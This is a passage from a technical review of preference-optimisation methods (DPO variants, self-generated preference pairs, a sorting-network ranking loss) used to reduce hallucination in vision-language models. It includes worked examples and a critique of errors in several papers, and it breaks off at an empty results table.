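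The answers share a prompt, which can reduce the cost further. Zhu and colleagues process the prompt once and reuse the stored result for every answer. The cost of attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, is then proportional to

$$N_x^2 + cN_xN_y + cN_y^2$$

for a prompt of $N_x$ tokens and $c$ answers of $N_y$ tokens. They found that Mult-DPO took about as long per step as DPO, because recommendation prompts are long and titles are short.

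VLM prompts are also long, since an image can take up hundreds of tokens or more. With a 1,000-token prompt and 200-token answers, the formula gives about a third more computation for four answers than for two, and about twice as much for eight. Much software repeats the prompt with every answer, in which case four answers take twice as much computation as two, and eight take four times as much.

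Memory can be the tighter limit. The softmax and set losses depend jointly on all the answers to a prompt, so the simplest implementation keeps the intermediate results for every answer until the backward pass. Gupta and colleagues fitted two prompts at a time on each 80 GB GPU when training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

A developer can avoid this because the gradient is a weighted sum over answers, with the pushes as weights. They can first compute all the scores without storing anything else, then work out the pushes and process the answers one by one. This requires one extra forward pass per answer.

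Gupta and colleagues also compared their set-level loss with DPO on Mistral-7B at equal training time, and the set-level loss performed better at every checkpoint. It did better with a quarter of the training data than DPO did with half. The training times exclude sampling and grading the extra answers.

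## Making preference data from the model's own answers

Every ranking loss needs answers that someone has put in order. *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2024) estimates that having people rate 10,000 examples costs about $3,000. Ranking four answers instead of two, or collecting new labels after each round of training, costs more.

Many developers instead ask a stronger model such as GPT-4 to write or grade the answers, but this has other problems. *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the errors an outside model inserts in an answer may not be ones the model in training would make. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) found that preferred and rejected answers in machine-made datasets often differ in length and style as well as accuracy.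 GPT-4 also grades several of the benchmarks, so a model trained on GPT-4's preferences may score better partly because it writes more like GPT-4.

Other recipes take the order from the way the developer produced the answers, with little or no outside judgement.

### A clean image against a distorted one

SeVa, a method by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, relies on the assumption that a model answers better from a clean image than from a distorted one. The model answers the same question twice, once with the clean image and once with a distorted copy, and the first answer becomes the preferred one. The developer drops pairs with identical answers and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. Both answers are paired with the clean image during training, so the distorted copy is used only to produce the rejected answer.

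The questions came from TextVQA and OCR-VQA, two datasets about text in pictures, such as the title on a book cover. Of 16,000 image-question pairs, about 8,000 remained after identical answers were removed. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on them took 0.7 hours on eight GPUs.

Zhu and colleagues compared six distortions. MM-Vet, the main test, uses GPT-4 to grade answers to questions that combine skills such as recognising objects, reading text and doing arithmetic.

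| Distortion behind the rejected answers | MM-Vet | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 30.5 | 85.9 |
| Mirror flip | 33.7 | 86.7 |
| Random crop, enlarged to full size | 33.8 | 86.8 |
| AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mix of changes | 35.0 | 86.5 |
| The mix used by MoCo, a method for training image encoders | 37.0 | 86.6 |
| Weak diffusion noise | 37.2 | 86.7 |
| Strong diffusion noise | 34.6 | 86.6 |

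Diffusion noise is random noise added to a picture in steps, and more steps leave less of the picture. In a finer comparison, the best setting was between about 500 and 800 steps. With more noise, DPO separated the two answers more widely during training, but the trained model was worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the most useful rejected answers are "hard negatives", which are wrong but still plausible.

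Mirror-flipping the image gave almost half of the best gain on MM-Vet, which is surprising because it removes nothing from the picture. The suggested explanation is that mirrored text is harder to read, and some MM-Vet questions require reading text. On POPE, the choice of distortion hardly mattered.

SeVa did better than continued SFT on 132,000 labelled examples, which brought the MM-Vet score only to 33.9. But SeVa's large gains are on tests that GPT-4 grades. Its score rose by 1.3 points on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, and fell by 1.3 on GQA, which asks short questions about photographs. The trained models also wrote longer answers, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign of more detail, but a model judge may score longer answers higher regardless of detail.

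Several distortions would give several rejected answers per prompt, and an appendix sketches a loss for that case without testing it. The derivation begins with the same softmax probability as Softmax-DPO but ends with

$$-\log\sigma\Big(s_w - \sum_l s_l\Big),$$

which is a different function. It adds up the rejected scores, where the softmax loss adds up their exponentials. With two rejected answers and all scores at zero, the loss is 0.693. If all three scores drop to −1, it falls to 0.313, although no answer has gained on any other. The softmax loss would stay at 1.099. The sketched loss therefore rewards the model for making every answer in the dataset less likely, which is likelihood displacement by design. A developer who wants to extend SeVa should use the softmax form.

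### Merging the distorted views

*SHAPE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reverses SeVa's preference order. It distorts the image in three ways (contrast, weak diffusion noise and gamma, a brightness adjustment) and has the model answer each version, then merge the answers into one summary. This summary is the preferred answer, and the model's ordinary reply to the clean image is the rejected one. Each distortion is meant to draw out different details, so that the summary covers more than any single reply. The procedure can be repeated with the newly trained model as the next reference model.

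According to the paper's formula, the model writes the summary from the candidate answers alone and can't check them against the picture, so the rule for merging them matters. Suppose each distorted view has an independent 20% chance of producing an answer that mentions a sink that isn't there. A summary that includes everything mentioned in any of the three answers will mention the sink 49% of the time, compared with 10% for one that includes only what at least two answers agree on. SHAPE's prompt asks for a comprehensive summary, which is closer to the first rule.

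SHAPE nevertheless reports much larger gains than SeVa. With the same source data, LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 30.5 to 41.8 on MM-Vet and from 85.9 to 93.9 on POPE. The POPE result needs confirmation from another group, partly because the paper contains errors. One table lists SeVa's weak noise at 89.4 on POPE, but that is the score on only one of POPE's three subsets, and SeVa's overall score was 86.7. One passage also describes the answers to distorted images as the rejected ones, which contradicts the method.

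SeVa uses answers to distorted images as its bad answers, while SHAPE summarises such answers to make its good ones. Both methods raise MM-Vet scores, but they also make the model write longer answers, which could explain part of the gains. SHAPE's longer answers are easy to explain, since a summary of several answers will usually be longer than one answer.

### The model as its own judge

SIMA, from Wang and colleagues, has the model grade its own answers and does not alter the image. For each of 17,000 prompts from LLaVA's instruction data, the model writes one answer by always choosing the most likely token and another by random sampling. It then compares them using a critic prompt that contains the image, the question, both answers, a reference answer from the dataset and two worked examples. The criteria are how accurately each answer describes objects, their relations and their attributes.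 The preferred and rejected answers form a DPO pair.

Wang and colleagues graded 500 pairs by hand to check the model's choices. The model agreed with them on 89.8% of the pairs, compared with 95.6% for GPT-4V. Without the three criteria in the prompt, the model's agreement fell to 78.2%.

The reference answer makes this task much easier because the model can compare the two answers with it instead of judging them against the picture. The 89.8% therefore does not show that the model can recognise its own visual errors. SIMA also depends indirectly on outside models, because GPT-4 helped create LLaVA's instruction data.

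With LLaVA-1.5-7B, SIMA reduced the share of descriptions that mention an absent object from 50.8% to 40.9%, but the MM-Vet score rose only from 30.5 to 31.6. A simpler method, which uses the reference answer as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one, reduced the share only to 47.3%. A likely reason is that the model did not write the reference answer, so DPO can separate the pair by style, whereas both of SIMA's answers come from the same model.

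Wadhawan and colleagues tested the released SIMA model on ten benchmarks and found that its average score changed by only about 0.1 points. Those benchmarks mostly measure general skills, so this doesn't contradict the drop in hallucinated objects. They also found that about 20% of SIMA's pairs consist of two identical answers. These pairs have no effect on training because the DPO gradient terms for the two answers cancel, and SeVa's filter would have removed them.

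### Attention as the judge

*MIA-DPO* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2024) deals with prompts that contain several images. Models often answer such prompts from the wrong image or mix up details from two images. The method creates these prompts cheaply by adding unrelated images to ordinary single-image questions. It places two to five images in a row, joins up to nine into a grid, or puts a small image inside a larger one. Each question includes a reference to the image it is about.

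To find bad answers, they look at attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each part of the input contributes as the model writes. For each sampled answer they compute

$$R = \frac{\text{attention to the image in question}}{\text{attention to all the images}}$$

and mark the answer as rejected if $R$ is at or below a threshold. For images in a row, the threshold is 0.7 with two images, 0.6 with three and 0.5 with four or five. Suppose a prompt shows a kitchen and a beach and asks what is on the kitchen table. If 65% of the attention goes to the kitchen, the answer becomes a rejected one. The preferred answer is always the dataset's reference answer.

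An answer can be correct despite low attention. A model can attend mostly to the beach and still name the objects on the table correctly, and DPO would then make that correct answer less likely. Liu, Zang and colleagues chose the thresholds from the distribution of attention ratios, although they could have used the reference answers to check correctness. They do filter out answers to which the model gave a low probability, and pairs whose answers differ too much in length or too little in wording, such as "apple" and "apples".

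| Average score | LLaVA-1.5-7B before | After | InternLM-XC2.5 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five multi-image tests | 40.4 | 43.4 | 53.6 | 57.9 |
| Seven single-image tests | 51.6 | 51.7 | 74.2 | 73.5 |

InternLM gained 11.1 points on Mantis and an average of about 2.7 on the other benchmarks. The filters remove only about 5% of the pairs, but without them LLaVA's average fell from 43.4 to 42.3, mostly because of one benchmark, BLINK. This is a large effect for so few pairs, so some of it may be variation between training runs. The reported ablations vary the filters and the image layouts but not the attention rule, so they don't show how much better the rule is than picking a sampled answer at random.

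### Weakened images and planted errors

Bootstrapped preference optimisation (BPO) rests on an idea similar to SeVa's. *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (2024) describes hallucination as a "preference" for the text the model saw in pretraining. BPO uses rejected answers that show this preference strongly. The model itself generates some of them from distorted images, and a text-only language model creates the others by editing common but false details into good answers. In both cases, the preferred answer is the dataset's own annotation.

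Only the rejected answers to distorted images come from the model itself. The planted errors need an outside language model, and the preferred answers need an annotated dataset. An edited answer has the same writer as the preferred one and keeps most of its wording, so the planted error is the main difference between them. An answer to a distorted image has a different writer from the annotation, so DPO can learn from differences in style, the same problem that hurt the simple baseline in the SIMA experiments.

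A later method, described in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025), needs no outside model because the model in training inserts the errors itself. It writes replacement sentences without seeing the image, guided towards objects that often occur together. The preferred answer may already contain mistakes, but the rejected one contains additional mistakes, so the preferred answer should still be the better one. This ordering is more reliable than the one image distortion produces, because the method adds errors directly to the answer.

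### Does a worse image give a worse answer?

SeVa and the image-based half of BPO assume that a model answers worse when its image is degraded. SMPRO extends this by using two noise levels and a reasoning prompt to create several grades of answer.

Damaging the image often leaves the answer unchanged. SeVa lost half its data because the answers were identical. *UMM-JEPA* (2026), which tests a new pretraining method, reports that blanking out half of the image patches lowered the accuracy of a comparison model, Qwen-VL, by only 2.3 points. This is a net figure, so more answers than that may have changed. For example, if 60 out of 1,000 answers went from right to wrong and 37 from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by 2.3 points, but the clean image would have produced the better answer in only 62% of the pairs where correctness differed.

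Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *VisualDeltas*. They shrank images to 10% of their original dimensions and had Qwen2.5-VL answer questions about both versions. They trained one model with DPO on all the resulting pairs of answers and another on only the pairs where the answer from the original image was right and the other was wrong. They trained a third with SFT on the correct answers from the original images. HiTab and WikiTQ are sets of questions about tables, which the model sees as images.

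| Model and data | Untrained | SFT | All pairs | Checked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, trained and tested on GQA | 39.95 | 43.05 | 43.35 | 47.50 |
| 7B, trained and tested on HiTab | 67.93 | 69.89 | 71.91 | 71.40 |
| 7B, trained on VQA photographs, tested on WikiTQ | 66.40 | 62.85 | 65.40 | 68.15 |
| 3B, trained on HiTab, tested on WikiTQ | 38.45 | 45.75 | 52.15 | 51.35 |

The unchecked pairs help, but how much depends on the task. Checking the answers made little difference on tables, where shrinking the image makes the text illegible. On GQA's photographs, checking more than doubled the gain, from 3.4 points to 7.55. A model can often still recognise a kitchen in a tiny photograph, so the difference between its two answers depends less on image quality.

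The preferred answer can also often be wrong. On GQA, the untrained 7B model got about 40% of the test questions right. If it did about as well on the training questions, roughly 60% of the unchecked pairs had a wrong preferred answer. DPO can still learn something from two wrong answers if one is closer to the truth. With short answers, though, both can be equally wrong, and a pair that prefers "red" to "green" for a blue car only teaches the model to say "red".

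A distortion can also be too strong. When the picture is nearly pure noise, the model may write something generic or absurd, and DPO can then train it to separate the two answers without teaching it anything about images. SeVa's drop from 37.2 to 34.6 under strong noise fits this explanation. *PEA-DPO* (2026) found a similar pattern with a loss that compares images instead of answers, where a completely black rejected image worked worse than one with only the key region removed.

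The remedy in both cases is to damage the part of the picture that the question depends on. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) does this for medical scans. A segmentation model finds the region that decides the answer, and the developer adds strong noise only there. For questions about the whole scan, such as whether it is an X-ray or an MRI, the developer adds much weaker noise everywhere. The method needs another outside model to do the segmentation.

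### Pictures that make the model hallucinate

Image distortion works least well on questions that the model answers without using the image. A model that mentions a sink in every kitchen will do so whether the image is clean or distorted. SeVa then discards the pair because the two answers are identical, even though training should correct this behaviour.

Yang and colleagues collect these cases for HII-DPO. As in their test of language patterns, they mask an object repeatedly until their detector, GroundingDINO, no longer finds it, then keep the pictures in which the model still describes it. The model then writes both versions of the sentence where the two answers in a pair diverge, and the detector checks which version names an absent object. Both answers are conditioned on the masked picture, so the model trains on the same image that led it to hallucinate.

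Yang and colleagues started from 8,000 photographs. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of descriptions mentioning an absent object fell from 52.7% to 4.0%. On their own collection of masked pictures, mentions of the masked object in descriptions fell from 68.6% to 18.8%. General ability changed little. The score on VQAv2, a test of short answers about photographs, fell from 78.5 to 77.8, and the score on MM-Vet rose from 31.0 to 33.8.

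Most of the headline drop probably doesn't come from the masked pictures, because SENTINEL, an earlier method that also builds its pairs sentence by sentence, had already reached 5.5%. HII-DPO's 1.5-point lead over SENTINEL also depends on its settings. Masking each object only once gave 9.2%, and changing the detector's confidence threshold from 0.35 gave 7.2% at 0.25 and 9.3% at 0.45, all worse than SENTINEL.

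The benchmark also counts hallucinations in the same 80 COCO object categories that the detector checks for the training data, so the model could learn to avoid hallucinating those objects and still hallucinate others. The result on masked pictures is better evidence for the method, since SENTINEL still mentioned the missing object in 38.8% of descriptions, about twice as often as HII-DPO.

### Length and style

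Wadhawan and colleagues measured how much the two answers in a pair differ in several datasets, using the number of word-level edits needed to turn one into the other and the difference in length. HA-DPO and POVID use GPT models to make their pairs, while RLAIF-V and CSR generate and score answers with open models.

| Dataset | Average word edits | Average length difference, in tokens | Pairs where the rejected answer is longer |
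|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 | 59% |
| POVID | 30 | 16 | 76% |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 | 55% |
| CSR | 97 | 27 | 62% |
| VaPR | 6 | 3 | 79% |

The last column matters for hallucination tests because a model that learns to write shorter descriptions has fewer chances to mention an object that isn't in the image. In VaPR the rejected answer is usually longer as well, but by only about one token, so length does little to distinguish the two answers.

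VaPR is Wadhawan and colleagues' dataset of 30,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o receives a reference answer and the type of task, and changes only the words that matter, for example turning "four planes" into "six planes". The prompts include a list of replacements that GPT-4o has used too often and should avoid. People checked 500 pairs and found that 97% met the criteria. The yes/no questions have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, because models such as LLaVA answer "yes" too often.

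On POVID, the model soon scored the preferred answer higher in every training pair, while on VaPR it improved gradually. This supports the worry that the model may learn length or style shortcuts from POVID, although POVID's errors may also just be easier to spot.

The results depend heavily on the starting model. Wadhawan and colleagues report average gains over ten benchmarks of 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 64.8 to 76.2 on LLaVA-Bench, a small set of open-ended questions graded by GPT-4, but fell from 85.9 to 85.4 on POPE. SFT on the same preferred answers made every model worse on most tests, so the gains come from the comparison with the rejected answers. VaPR needs an outside editor, but Qwen3-32B, an open text-only model, can replace GPT-4o. Models trained with Qwen3-32B as the editor reached 99% of the performance of those trained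 with GPT-4o.

### Easy pairs and hard pairs

DA-DPO keeps the data as it is and changes how much each pair counts. Qiu and colleagues estimate how easily the two answers can be told apart in two ways. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, compares each answer with the picture. LLaVA supplies the log-probability of each answer. The two gaps, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, go into a weighted average, to which Qiu and colleagues add 1. The result, $\hat\beta$, multiplies the gap between the scores:

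$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big).$$

An easy pair thus gets a multiplier near 2 and a hard pair one near 1. At the start of training, this works against the method's aim of restraining the easy pairs, because an easy pair gets twice the push of a hard one. But the easy pair's loss also flattens out sooner. Once the score gap passes about 0.88, the easy pair gets the smaller push, and at a gap of 2 the pushes are 0.036 for the easy pair and 0.119 for the hard one.

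Qiu and colleagues trained on BPO's pairs. For the 7B model, their DPO baseline is the model that BPO's developers released.

| Model and test | Before training | DPO | DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, descriptions naming an absent object (lower is better) | 54.7 | 43.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, GQA | 62.0 | 45.3 | 59.8 |
| 7B, SEED-Bench (multiple choice) | 66.1 | 57.8 | 64.8 |
| 13B, descriptions naming an absent object (lower is better) | 56.3 | 39.0 | 37.0 |
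| 13B, GQA | 63.0 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| 13B, SEED-Bench (multiple choice) | 67.5 | 53.5 | 61.4 |

The weights recover much of the general ability that plain DPO loses on this data. The 17-point fall on GQA may be specific to the released 7B model, since the 13B model lost only two points. SEED-Bench scores fell at both sizes, which is stronger evidence of a real loss of ability.

Discarding the easy pairs worked less well than weighting them. Removing the easiest half of the data brought the 7B model's GQA score to 56.3, but its SEED-Bench score fell to 52.2, below plain DPO.

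Qiu and colleagues also sorted the data by difficulty and trained a separate model on each quarter. With CLIP as the difficulty measure, the easiest quarter barely reduced hallucination, to 52.7%, while the hardest reduced it to 41.3%. With LLaVA's probabilities as the measure, the second-hardest quarter did best, at 42.3%, and the hardest reached only 46.7%. Qiu and colleagues suspect that some rejected answers in the hardest quarter are correct. If so, selecting harder pairs would also bring in more mislabelled ones.

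## Ranking groups of self-generated answers with a sorting network

SeVa distorts each image once and gets one rejected answer per question. Swetha, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SMPRO*, distort it at two strengths and have the model answer several times at each, which gives nine answers per question. They sort the answers into three groups by the amount of noise in the image and train the model to score every answer in a cleaner group above every answer in a noisier one. The loss does not constrain the order within each group.

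The loss uses a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. It is not a neural network and has no weights to train.

### Nine answers from three versions of an image

Swetha and colleagues take their images and questions from POVID's training set, which was built from LLaVA's instruction data. They make two noisy copies of each image, with 500 and 800 steps of diffusion noise, roughly the ends of the range that worked best for SeVa. LLaVA-OneVision, the open VLM they later train, answers each question up to three times from each version of the image, including the clean one.

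To avoid near-copies, Swetha and colleagues sample at a high temperature, which makes less likely words more common, and add a request for detail or reasoning to the question. For a question about the main colours of a passenger jet, the added text also asks about its shape, pattern and shades. These prompts raised MATTR-50, a measure of vocabulary variety within stretches of 50 words, by 19.3%. This measure covers only wording, so the content of the answers could still be much the same.

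Ranking groups of answers is useful because many questions about images have no single right answer. Two accurate descriptions of a kitchen can mention different things, and a model judge may rank them differently from one run to the next. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also scores several answers at once, works best when an answer is plainly right or wrong. Having several answers in the top group also helps when the model is weak, because one answer may include a detail that another leaves out.

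Nine answers form 36 pairs. Nine of those pairs compare answers from the same group, and the loss ignores them. The other 27 are between groups.

The order of the groups rests on the same assumption as SeVa's pairs, that a model answers worse from a worse image. Swetha and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of people holding a snowboard. The model counts two people in its answers from the clean image, but it counts one in an answer from a noisy image and finds nobody in another. Their jet example supports the assumption less clearly, because one answer from the noisier image describes the jet as white with stripes, which isn't obviously worse than an answer from a less noisy image that gives it "some shades of purple".

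The paper does not describe a check on the order or a filter for noisy-image answers that are as good as the clean-image answers. SeVa's filter, which drops identical answers, would remove few of them, since longer answers sampled at a high temperature are rarely identical. A correct description can therefore end up in the bottom group.

### Sorting with partial swaps

SMPRO uses odd-even sorting, which compares only neighbours. It compares positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4 in odd rounds, and positions 2 and 3, 4 and 5 in even rounds, and so on down the list. It swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order. A list of nine needs nine rounds of four comparisons.

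Ordinary sorting gives a model nothing to learn from. A small change in a score usually leaves the order as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Sorting Networks for Scalable Sorting and Ranking Supervision*, got around this with partial swaps. If the upper position holds $a$ and the lower one holds $b$, then after the swap

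$$\text{upper} = f\,a + (1-f)\,b, \qquad \text{lower} = (1-f)\,a + f\,b,$$

where $f$ is the share that stays in place. It depends on the gap $a-b$. In SMPRO's version,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\kappa x) + \frac{1}{2}, \qquad x = a-b.$$

When $a$ is much larger than $b$, $f$ is close to 1 and the values barely change. When they are equal, $f$ is 0.5 and both positions get the average. The steepness $\kappa$ sets how quickly $f$ goes from 0 to 1, and as it grows, the partial swap approaches an ordinary swap.

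The 2021 paper used the logistic function for $f$, the same curve as in DPO. *Monotonic Differentiable Sorting Networks* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2022) showed that with this function, raising an input can lower an output, so some gradients point the wrong way. For example, the logistic swap of 1 and 0 puts 0.269 in the lower position, where an exact sort would put 0. If the larger number rises from 1 to 5, the value in the lower position drops to 0.033. With the arctangent at steepness 1, the same change raises that value from 0.25 to 0.314, and it never falls as the larger number grows.

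This matters in practice at SMPRO's list length. Petersen and colleagues trained a network to put images of four-digit numbers in order, using only the correct order of each list as the training signal. With nine images per list, it got the whole order right 63.8% of the time with the arctangent and 37.2% with the logistic function.

### A small sort by hand

Suppose that partway through training, an answer from the clean kitchen photograph has a score of 0, one from the weakly distorted version has 1, and one from the strongly distorted version has −1. The model ranks the first two in the wrong order.

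SMPRO feeds the network plain log-ratios, without DPO's factor $\beta$, so the steepness scales their differences as $\beta$ does in DPO. In the examples here the steepness equals $\beta$, so the input to the arctangent is the gap between two scores. The answers enter the network in the order clean, weak, strong, and the highest score should come out at the top.

1. Round one compares positions 1 and 2, which hold 0 and 1. The gap is −1, so $f = 0.25$. Position 1 becomes $0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$ and position 2 becomes 0.25.
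2. Round two compares positions 2 and 3, which hold 0.25 and −1. The gap is 1.25 and $f = 0.785$. Position 2 becomes −0.018 and position 3 becomes −0.732.
3. Round three compares positions 1 and 2 again. The gap is 0.768 and $f = 0.709$. Position 1 becomes 0.526 and position 2 becomes 0.206.

Where each answer went matters more than the blended numbers. Multiplying the shares from the three rounds gives a table called the permutation matrix, whose entries work like probabilities.

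| | Clean | Weak noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.349 | 0.589 | 0.063 |
| Position 2 | 0.490 | 0.358 | 0.152 |
| Position 3 | 0.161 | 0.054 | 0.785 |

Every column sums to 1 because each answer must end up in a position, and every row sums to 1 because each position must hold an answer. Petersen and colleagues prove that this is true of any network of partial swaps.

Training uses binary cross-entropy to compare the matrix with the correct one, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry $p$ contributes $-\log p$ if it should be 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ if it should be 0. Here the average over the nine entries is 0.483. If the clean-image answer scored 1 and the weak-noise answer scored 0, the first two columns would swap and the average would fall to 0.313.

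### From positions to groups

With three answers per group, nobody knows which of the clean-image answers should come first, so there is no correct matrix to compare with. The solution is to add up rows. The top three positions belong to the clean-image group, so the sum of an answer's first three entries is its probability of landing somewhere in that group. If $q_{g,i}$ is the probability that answer $i$ lands in the positions of group $g$, and $t_{g,i}$ is 1 if it belongs there and 0 if it doesn't, the loss is

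$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{GN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\text{BCE}(q_{g,i},\,t_{g,i}),$$

with $N$ answers, $G$ groups and BCE for binary cross-entropy. Moving an answer within its own group's positions changes nothing.

*Learning by Sorting* (Shvetsova, Petersen and colleagues, 2023) introduced this loss to train image encoders to place altered copies of a photograph closer to the original than they place other photographs. SMPRO keeps the swap, the row sums and the cross-entropy, and extends them from two groups to any number.

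For the four kitchen descriptions, with A and B preferred to C and D and scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the sorting-network loss is 0.276. The pushes are +0.057 on A, +0.102 on B, −0.102 on C and −0.057 on D. The largest are on B and C, the answers on either side of the border between the groups, whereas the simple set-level loss pushed A harder than B.

The sorting loss also penalises neglecting an answer. It is 0.523 in the earlier lopsided case, where B had fallen below C and D, and 0.470 when all four scores are equal.

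Emphasising the border is risky when labels are wrong. A correct description from a noisy image is likely to have one of the higher scores in its group, which puts it near the border, where the loss pushes it down hardest. Shvetsova and colleagues measured a version of this problem. When they filled training batches with extra photographs of the same kind of object, which the loss wrongly treats as different, their encoder's accuracy on a nearest-neighbour test fell from 60.5% to 56.9%.

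The loss also depends on the order in which the answers are listed, which affects SMPRO from the first training step. All nine scores are then zero, so every partial swap is an even mix. Each answer should have a one-in-three chance of landing in the top group, but nine rounds of neighbour swaps don't mix the list that thoroughly. The first two answers have a 66% chance, the third has 48%, and the last has 4%. Since the clean-image answers come first in the list, the loss gives the model credit for an order it hasn't learned. It also treats the third clean-image answer differently from the other two only because of its position.

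Shvetsova and colleagues found that sorting each group by its current scores before the network runs raised their nearest-neighbour accuracy from 59.5% to 60.5%. The description of SMPRO does not include this step.

The steepness also matters, and Swetha and colleagues don't report theirs. A 200-token description can easily gain 10 units of log-probability relative to another. At a steepness of 0.1, that gap gives $f = 0.75$, a very soft swap, and at a steepness of 1 it gives 0.97. Petersen and colleagues used about 47 for lists of nine, while Shvetsova and colleagues used 1 for lists of eleven. Shvetsova and colleagues also found that the best value depends on the length of the list. When they increased the negative examples from 10 to 20 at the same steepness, nearest-neighbour accuracy dropped from 60.5% to 54.6%, and a steepness of 8 recovered most of the loss.

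### Does the loss reduce to DPO?

Swetha and colleagues state that with two groups of one answer each, their loss "reduces precisely to the DPO formulation". A single comparison orders the two answers, so the permutation matrix has $f$ on the diagonal and $1-f$ elsewhere. All four entries contribute equally to the loss, which is $-\log f(s_w - s_l)$.

DPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l)$. The loss from SMPRO's swap is the same if $f$ is the logistic function, as in the 2021 paper that SMPRO cites for the swap. However, SMPRO prints the arctangent formula for $f$, which gives a different loss.

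| Score gap | DPO loss | Arctangent loss | DPO push | Arctangent push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.000 | 3.451 | 1.000 | 0.099 |
| −5 | 5.007 | 2.767 | 0.993 | 0.195 |
| −1 | 1.313 | 1.386 | 0.731 | 0.637 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.637 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.288 | 0.269 | 0.212 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.032 | 0.00005 | 0.003 |

The losses are close between −1 and 1, so a run whose score gaps stay small would produce nearly the same training curve with either function. This may be why the two curves match closely, as the paper reports, although it doesn't show them.

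The two losses differ in the tails. When the model strongly prefers the wrong answer, DPO's loss grows in proportion to the gap and its gradient stays near its maximum size. The arctangent loss grows only with the logarithm of the gap, and at a gap of −10 its gradient is a tenth the size of DPO's. Changing the steepness doesn't remove this difference. With a steepness of $\pi/4$, the two losses have the same slope at a gap of zero, but the arctangent loss at −10 is still only 3.2.

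This could be an advantage for self-generated data, where a pair with a very negative gap is often mislabelled, for example because a good answer happened to come from the noisy image. DPO pushes hardest on those pairs, while the arctangent loss pushes on them only weakly. However, the arctangent loss keeps widening gaps that are already wide. At a gap of 10 its push is small, but about 70 times DPO's.

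Nobody has tested whether either effect matters in practice. It would take one run with each function on the same pairs.

### A penalty that points the wrong way

The full SMPRO loss adds a term that covers only the preferred group:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{|G_{\text{pos}}|}\sum_{i\in G_{\text{pos}}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_i\mid x)},$$

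with $\alpha = 0.17$. Swetha and colleagues describe it as a KL constraint that stops the model from drifting away from the reference model on the preferred answers. They add it because, like most preference losses, theirs suffers from over-optimisation.

As printed, the added term does the reverse. Training lowers the loss, and this term falls when the preferred answers become less likely. A KL penalty averages the same log-ratio over answers from the model being trained, but the preferred answers here come from the reference model, which is the model before training. Averaged over the reference model's answers, the log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one, so lowering it moves the two models further apart.

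The kitchen question "Is there a sink in this picture?" shows the effect. Outcome A was the better model, and outcome B moved most of the probability to unrelated text. The totals below use DPO's loss as the ranking term.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss | 0.626 | 0.585 |
| With the penalty as printed | 0.744 | 0.467 |
| With the penalty's sign reversed | 0.508 | 0.703 |

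The printed penalty makes the worse model's small lead much larger. Reversing the sign puts the better model in front.

The printed loss has no minimum, because lowering every answer's log-probability by the same amount leaves the ranking term unchanged while the penalty keeps falling. The penalty's weight of 0.17 isn't negligible. With a single pair at steepness 1, the ranking term's upward push on the preferred answer drops below 0.17 once the gap in log-ratios passes about 1.2. Beyond that gap, the printed penalty outweighs the push, and the preferred answer becomes less likely.

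The model improved in the experiments, so the code probably differs from the published description. The description of the sort has a matching error. It puts the scores in ascending order but lists the preferred group first. Taken literally, this trains the model to give the preferred answers the lowest scores. Ascending order is correct in Shvetsova and colleagues' work, where the sorted numbers are distances and smaller is better.

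A mistakenly inverted ratio would explain both problems. If the code divides the reference model's probability by the trained model's, rather than the reverse, then preferred answers get low values, ascending order is correct, and the penalty has the right sign. One sentence in the paper describes the quantity as a ratio "between the reference and alignment model", but the formula and a figure caption both put the trained model's probability in the numerator.

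With the sign reversed, the penalty amounts to SFT on the model's own clean-image answers, at a weight of 0.17. That is a sensible guard against likelihood displacement, and it would fit the paper's criticism that DPO methods focus on pushing bad answers down. But part of SMPRO's gain could then come from the penalty instead of the ranking, and the paper reports no run without the penalty.

### Results with the larger model

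Swetha and colleagues trained the 7-billion and 0.5-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision and tested the larger one on five benchmarks. The cognition part of MME covers commonsense reasoning, arithmetic, translation and code, and is scored out of 800. MMStar is multiple-choice, like MMBench, but its questions are meant to be unanswerable without the image. In LLaVA-Wild, a model grades open-ended answers, and AI2D contains questions about science diagrams.

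| 7-billion-parameter model | MME cognition | MMBench | MMStar | LLaVA-Wild | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
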